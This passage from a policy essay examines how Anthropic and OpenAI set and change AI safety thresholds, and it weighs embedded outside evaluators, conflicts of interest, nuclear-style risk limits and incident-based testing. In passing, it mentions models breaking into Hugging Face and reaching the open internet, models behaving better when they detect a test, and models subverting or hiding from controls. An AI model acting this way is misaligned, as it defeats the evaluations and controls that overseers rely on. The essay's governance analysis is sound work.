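Outsiders have more influence over the test tasks than over the other decisions. A scientist at SecureBio can decide how hard a virology question should be, but not whether persuasion gets a threshold or what a company must do when its model passes. American and European legislators name some of the harms and require notice of changes, but leave most other decisions to developers.

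The outside evaluators are also a small group. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, works with AISI, and gives technical help to the European AI Office. A regulator that wants a second opinion on a company's tests may end up asking people who advised the company.

### From test results to an official finding

Anthropic's July 2026 policy gives the main decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy. Internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues comment on it. The two executives then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of its directors.

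The board and the Trust have to approve a Risk Report only when a decision to go ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already create.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which the company is rewriting, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

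| Decision | Who proposes | Who approves | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: finding on a threshold | Internal experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Anthropic: change to a threshold | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, after consulting the Trust | Board |
| OpenAI: finding on a threshold | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designate | Board |
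| OpenAI: change to a threshold | Safety Advisory Group reviews and recommends | Chief executive or designate | Board |

At both companies, the chief executive rules on thresholds and is also responsible for revenue. This has some merit, because he has the power to stop a project and can't later claim he wasn't told. But it is also an obvious conflict of interest, and most of the checks on it apply only after he has decided. Anthropic's board could presumably overrule him, but the policy doesn't require it to vote on an ordinary finding. The Trust must be consulted on a change to a threshold but can't veto it.

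In April 2026, Anthropic authorised the Trust to request an outside review of any Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. The Trust did not request a review of the August report, and Mowshowitz thinks it should at least request one next time.

Anthropic's employees are another check, and recent revisions have weakened it a little. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic promised comments from "separate internal reviewers", while version 3.4 says only that the company will solicit internal feedback. Under version 3.0, all staff with regular clearance also received the unredacted report. Since July, the policy has required Anthropic to share it with at least 200 employees, and the rest of the regular staff see a lightly redacted version. Anthropic explained that some information is too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company. Employees can still report breaches of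 the policy anonymously. An outside firm also checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

The staff who prepare the findings matter as much as the executives who sign them, because executives mostly see what the staff choose to test. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI reportedly did so at the end of July, weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face.

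OpenAI denied the *Financial Times* report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, a technology news site, adding that the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) writes that the *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its report, and that nobody disputes that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for the separate subjects. Constantin also admits that The Next Web should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its article.

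The two sides therefore agree on much of the arrangement but disagree about whether it still amounts to a team. Specialists in each subject may well do better work than generalists. But the three subjects OpenAI named are the three tracked categories in its framework, so no one below Jain is clearly responsible for a danger outside those categories, such as manipulation, or one that combines two of them. Whether that matters depends on how much time and staff she has for such dangers, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

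### Why Anthropic separated its promises from its advice

The ability to rewrite a threshold gives more power than deciding whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic made its most extensive rewrite in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy separated what the company would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do.

Anthropic gave several reasons. It had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but found that its models often ended up in a "zone of ambiguity". They did well enough on most quick biological tests that Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. Slower studies didn't help much, because stronger models came out before the results did. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and were more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

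The last reason was that one company couldn't meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND judged that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would likely require help from the national security community. Anthropic said it could have made compliance easy by defining its future safeguards loosely, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

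The companies face a collective action problem, in which each one's best choice depends on what the others do. Anthropic argued that if one developer pauses and the rest continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It conceded that this had not yet happened.

In an analysis for GovAI, an AI governance research centre, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund write that they disliked Anthropic's policy change at first but came to accept it in part. They point out that the old promise to pause always had exceptions. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version widened this exception to cover any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The old policy started from strict safeguards that Anthropic might relax if competitors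 were lax, while the new one starts from weaker safeguards that Anthropic will strengthen if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead.

Williams and Freund also relay the argument that Anthropic's old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. Version 3.0 gave the declaration milder consequences. That should make the company more honest about its findings, but it also makes those findings matter less, and any version of the policy will involve this trade-off as long as the company judges its own results. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. This is consistent with the argument, since by then the finding required little that the company wasn't already doing, but one case can't show that it would have kept quiet under the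 old rules.

Williams and Freund's remaining objections are about control. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and it must get an independent review only in narrow circumstances. Version 3.0 also removed nuclear and radiological risks and dropped its references to cyber operations, without explanation. Williams and Freund suggest some remedies that would be easy to adopt, such as minimum staffing for safety goals and board approval before Anthropic releases a model above a certain capability level. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises and leave out the new reports.

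### Rules that companies take seriously but not literally

After reading Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, Mowshowitz wrote that he takes such policies seriously but no longer literally. He expects the company to reword a threshold, or find another way to ignore it, if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if the model is technically below it but obviously dangerous in the way the threshold was meant to capture.

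Anthropic dropped its entry-level research threshold less than three weeks after conceding that it was getting hard to rule out a model crossing it. But it published a sabotage report for that model as a precaution. Several developers have also applied stronger safeguards without confirming that they had to. Mowshowitz himself thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions about what to release and when.

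Even if the decisions are good, the wording of a rule matters, because a literal rule protects people who don't trust the decision-makers or who worry about their successors. It also protects a company's own staff from rationalising under pressure to release a model. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes relax a rule, because otherwise they would never dare to write a strict one. But he wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a model is about to cross the threshold.

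Anthropic's procedure doesn't set such a bar. The company has to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may first see a more lenient threshold on the day the company starts using it. A waiting period would help. For example, a company could promise to apply any relaxed threshold only to models whose training starts at least three months after publication, and to apply stricter ones at once. It could still correct a badly worded rule, but it couldn't relax a threshold to let through a model it had already tested.

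### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 both companies began to let outsiders work on their premises. Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, argues for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). External evaluators used to get the final version of a model shortly before its release. By then, a company may have been using the model internally for months, and much of the risk depends on its monitoring and procedures, which evaluators cannot test by questioning the model. Models may also detect a test and behave better during it. Apollo argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

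Anthropic went first. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR has employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace in Anthropic's offices and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto their conclusions.

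Sam Altman promised "employee level" access at OpenAI as well. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that builds tools for overseeing AI) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but said the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

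| Evaluator | Host | Arrangement | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Risk assessments, including the pace of automated research |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Partnership led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business | Tests of models, alignment and safeguards |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with access limited to an agreed scope | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them |
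| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks on site | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are |

These evaluators have different amounts of control over the test tasks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of tests that OpenAI wrote, including how well they capture deception and manipulation. A reviewer who finds a missing task can say so publicly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a broader investigation. Apollo's staff will examine whether training rewards a model for subverting its controls, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone reading the model's reasoning would notice it. METR's study at Anthropic was broader still, but it measured progress towards a threshold that Anthropic had written. None of the published arrangements lets an evaluator add a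 harm to the company's list, change a pass mark or delay a release.

### Redactions and money

Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have some right to explain what they couldn't show. METR used this right in its study of Anthropic, and Apollo Research may publicly describe the limits of its work at OpenAI. These rights prevent a company from passing off a restricted review as a complete one, but they don't give readers the withheld evidence.

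Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic in November about the redactions in METR's report. On 4 December White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the unredacted report or the missing information because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Legislators who want to oversee the finding therefore have to trust the six people whom the company admitted to its offices.

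Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that nobody should rely on METR as such a check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges doubts that METR's staff would meet the legal standard of independence for accountants. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but Gyges objects that METR is too small and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

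The objection about authority is correct, because an AI company can dismiss its evaluator, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. The objection about independence is less conclusive. METR (2026) publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence in May, and in November it challenged the phrase "less than a factor of 2", which an evaluator eager to please would be unlikely to do. However, METR agreed with Anthropic in both reviews that the overall risk was low, so these reviews didn't test its independence in a case where it thinks a risk is high and the company wants to go ahead.

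Funding raises a similar problem. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) describes work that Accenture, a consulting firm, will do for Anthropic, with each company expecting to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but it sells advice on deploying AI, so it probably wants good relations with a leading AI supplier.

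Nonprofits have subtler ties to AI companies. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that in 2025 it got 32 percent of its revenue from employees of Anthropic and 6 percent from employees of OpenAI, all as unrestricted donations. It had carried out no paid evaluations. Any bias may even work against OpenAI, which Transluce is assessing, because Transluce gets about five times as much from the staff of its rival Anthropic. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and AI companies give it access to their models and free usage. Publishing these figures lets readers judge the possible bias for themselves, but a pooled fund that companies had to pay into would remove more of the problem.

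### Standards set by government

A government can bind every developer at once, which answers Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0. Anthropic wrote in that version that outside bodies should ultimately judge which safety arguments are adequate, probably through regulation. California's November recommendations and the bills in Congress would partly achieve this.

British nuclear safety offers a precedent for how a regulator can set an acceptable level of risk. In the 1980s, Frank Layfield led a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a planned reactor, and recommended that the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. The Executive published a document setting them out in 1988 and revised it in 1992.

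The Executive based its limits on risks that people already ran. Workers in the most dangerous industries faced roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying at work each year, and the Executive made this the upper limit for any worker. It set a lower limit for the public, one in ten thousand, because people living near a plant haven't chosen the danger. That was about the yearly risk of dying on British roads. It considered a risk below one in a million broadly acceptable.

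Between those two levels, an operator must keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose 5,000 people near a plant each face a yearly risk of death of 4 in 100,000, and a new pump would halve it. Over 30 years the pump would prevent 5,000 × 0.00002 × 30 = 3 deaths. If society values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £6 million. The operator would have to buy the pump at £6 million and probably at £10 million, but not at £200 million. This test is stricter than the rule that Alder should act when p × L exceeds C, because it is designed to favour safety when cost and benefit are close.

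Some of this would transfer to AI. The regulator published a figure for tolerable risk and the reasons for it, operators did the engineering, and inspectors judged the result. An AI regulator could likewise publish such a figure and leave developers to choose the tasks.

The numerical limits used for nuclear risk would transfer badly to AI. Engineers can count how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable records for predicting how often gangs will attempt an attack, and gangs change their methods when a defence works. A reactor mainly endangers people nearby, so limiting each person's risk keeps the total small, but AI can affect everyone. A yearly risk of death of one in a million, "broadly acceptable" for one person near a reactor, would mean 8,000 expected deaths a year across eight billion people. An AI regulator would therefore also need to limit total harm. British inspectors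 can also refuse a licence before a reactor starts, while most governments have no such power over a model in training.

The main practical objection to government standards is that officials lack the evidence and the specialists to write good ones. Byrne's failed request illustrates the lack of evidence, which a legal right to the information would solve. The shortage of specialists is harder to fix, because a frontier model may be out of date in months, whereas a reactor runs for decades. China's content rules show that a state can choose the harms and set the pass marks, but a bank of test questions is much easier to specify than a test of whether a model can automate research.

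### Asking the public how much risk to accept

Regulators who decide how much risk is tolerable still make a value judgment for other people. Public deliberation would let a representative group make that judgment after hearing experts and debating it. It is most appealing for questions of risk tolerance, where specialists have no special authority.

Suppose Alder convenes a panel of 100 people that includes patients and nurses. With the figures used earlier, gangs attempt 200 attacks a year without AI and succeed 5 percent of the time, for 10 successful attacks. With the model, they attempt 300 and succeed 8 percent of the time, for 24. The panel decides, without needing to look at the forty exercises, that it would accept one extra successful attack a year in return for the model's benefits. Alder's engineers then have a target for their safeguards, which must prevent 13 of the 14 extra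 successful attacks, or about 93 percent.

However, people's answers depend on how the question is worded. "One in a million" and "8,000 deaths a year" can describe the same risk, and whoever writes the briefing papers can choose which to use. Alder's target also depends on the guess of 300 attempts. With 600, there would be 38 extra attacks, and the safeguards would have to stop 37 of them.

In one trial on a related question, in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them online. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. This shows that public views can shape a real system at modest cost. But participants chose how a chatbot should behave, which most people can picture from experience, rather than how much risk of disaster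 to accept. Anthropic also kept control of how it combined the statements and whether it used the model. A panel on risk tolerance would need a sponsor who promised in advance to follow its answer, or at least to explain publicly why not. People outside the United States would also have as much at stake in that answer as Americans.

### Searching without a list

Many of the surprises of 2026 were not on anyone's list. OpenAI's staff noticed new failures while using a long-running model, and Anthropic went back through old test records and discovered that its models had reached the open internet. In an open-ended search, investigators look for such surprises deliberately by reading records of what models did, talking to staff and trying unusual uses, without a particular threshold in mind.

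Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to "identify blind spots", but most of the published agreements begin with a named subject, such as subversion, so they only partly test that idea. A better test would reserve some time for whatever the evaluators found most worrying.

The objection is that such a search has no pass mark and no natural end. A company could look for an afternoon, find nothing and announce that it had searched. Statistics offers a partial remedy in the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed in wartime codebreaking:

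chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total cases

Suppose investigators find 400 cases of misbehaviour in Alder's records and sort them into kinds, and 20 of the kinds appear only once. About 5 percent of further cases (20/400) will be of a kind nobody has seen. Alder could promise to keep searching until this figure fell below 1 percent. But the estimate doesn't account for damage, so the last 1 percent might include the worst kind. It also assumes investigators recognise misbehaviour when they see it, which is doubtful if a model hides it well.

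Someone also has to act on any new danger the search finds. Anthropic's channel for anonymous reports covers breaches of its policy, so it doesn't cover a danger the policy never mentions. A company could fix this by giving investigators the right to put a new danger before the board, which would have to add it to the list or publish a reason for refusing.

### Updating the list from incidents

The last alternative is to base the list on incidents. OpenAI improvised a version of this when it decided to rewrite its framework after the Hugging Face breach. A formal rule might require a new test within 90 days of any incident that harms an outsider, so that nobody has to foresee the danger or persuade a sceptical executive that it is real.

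Using incidents to choose which tests go on the list would depend on good investigations. In July 2026 METR outlined the questions that outside investigators should answer after an AI system acts against human intentions, and the access they might need. If the company alone explains what happened, it may attribute the incident to a configuration error when the cause was the model's behaviour, and the wrong test would then go on the list.

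Incidents are a poor guide to irreversible harms, such as an engineered epidemic. Slow harms, such as a gradual shift in political opinion, may never produce an event that anyone reports. Companies with good monitoring would also report more incidents than careless ones, so they might look worse.

Aviation has reduced the last problem by collecting near misses. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to send confidential reports to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. A similar system could work for AI misuse, because most attacks fail. If a receptionist at one hospital had refused to give a password to a cloned voice and somebody had recorded the call, Alder could have added a telephone exercise before the gang tried a second hospital.
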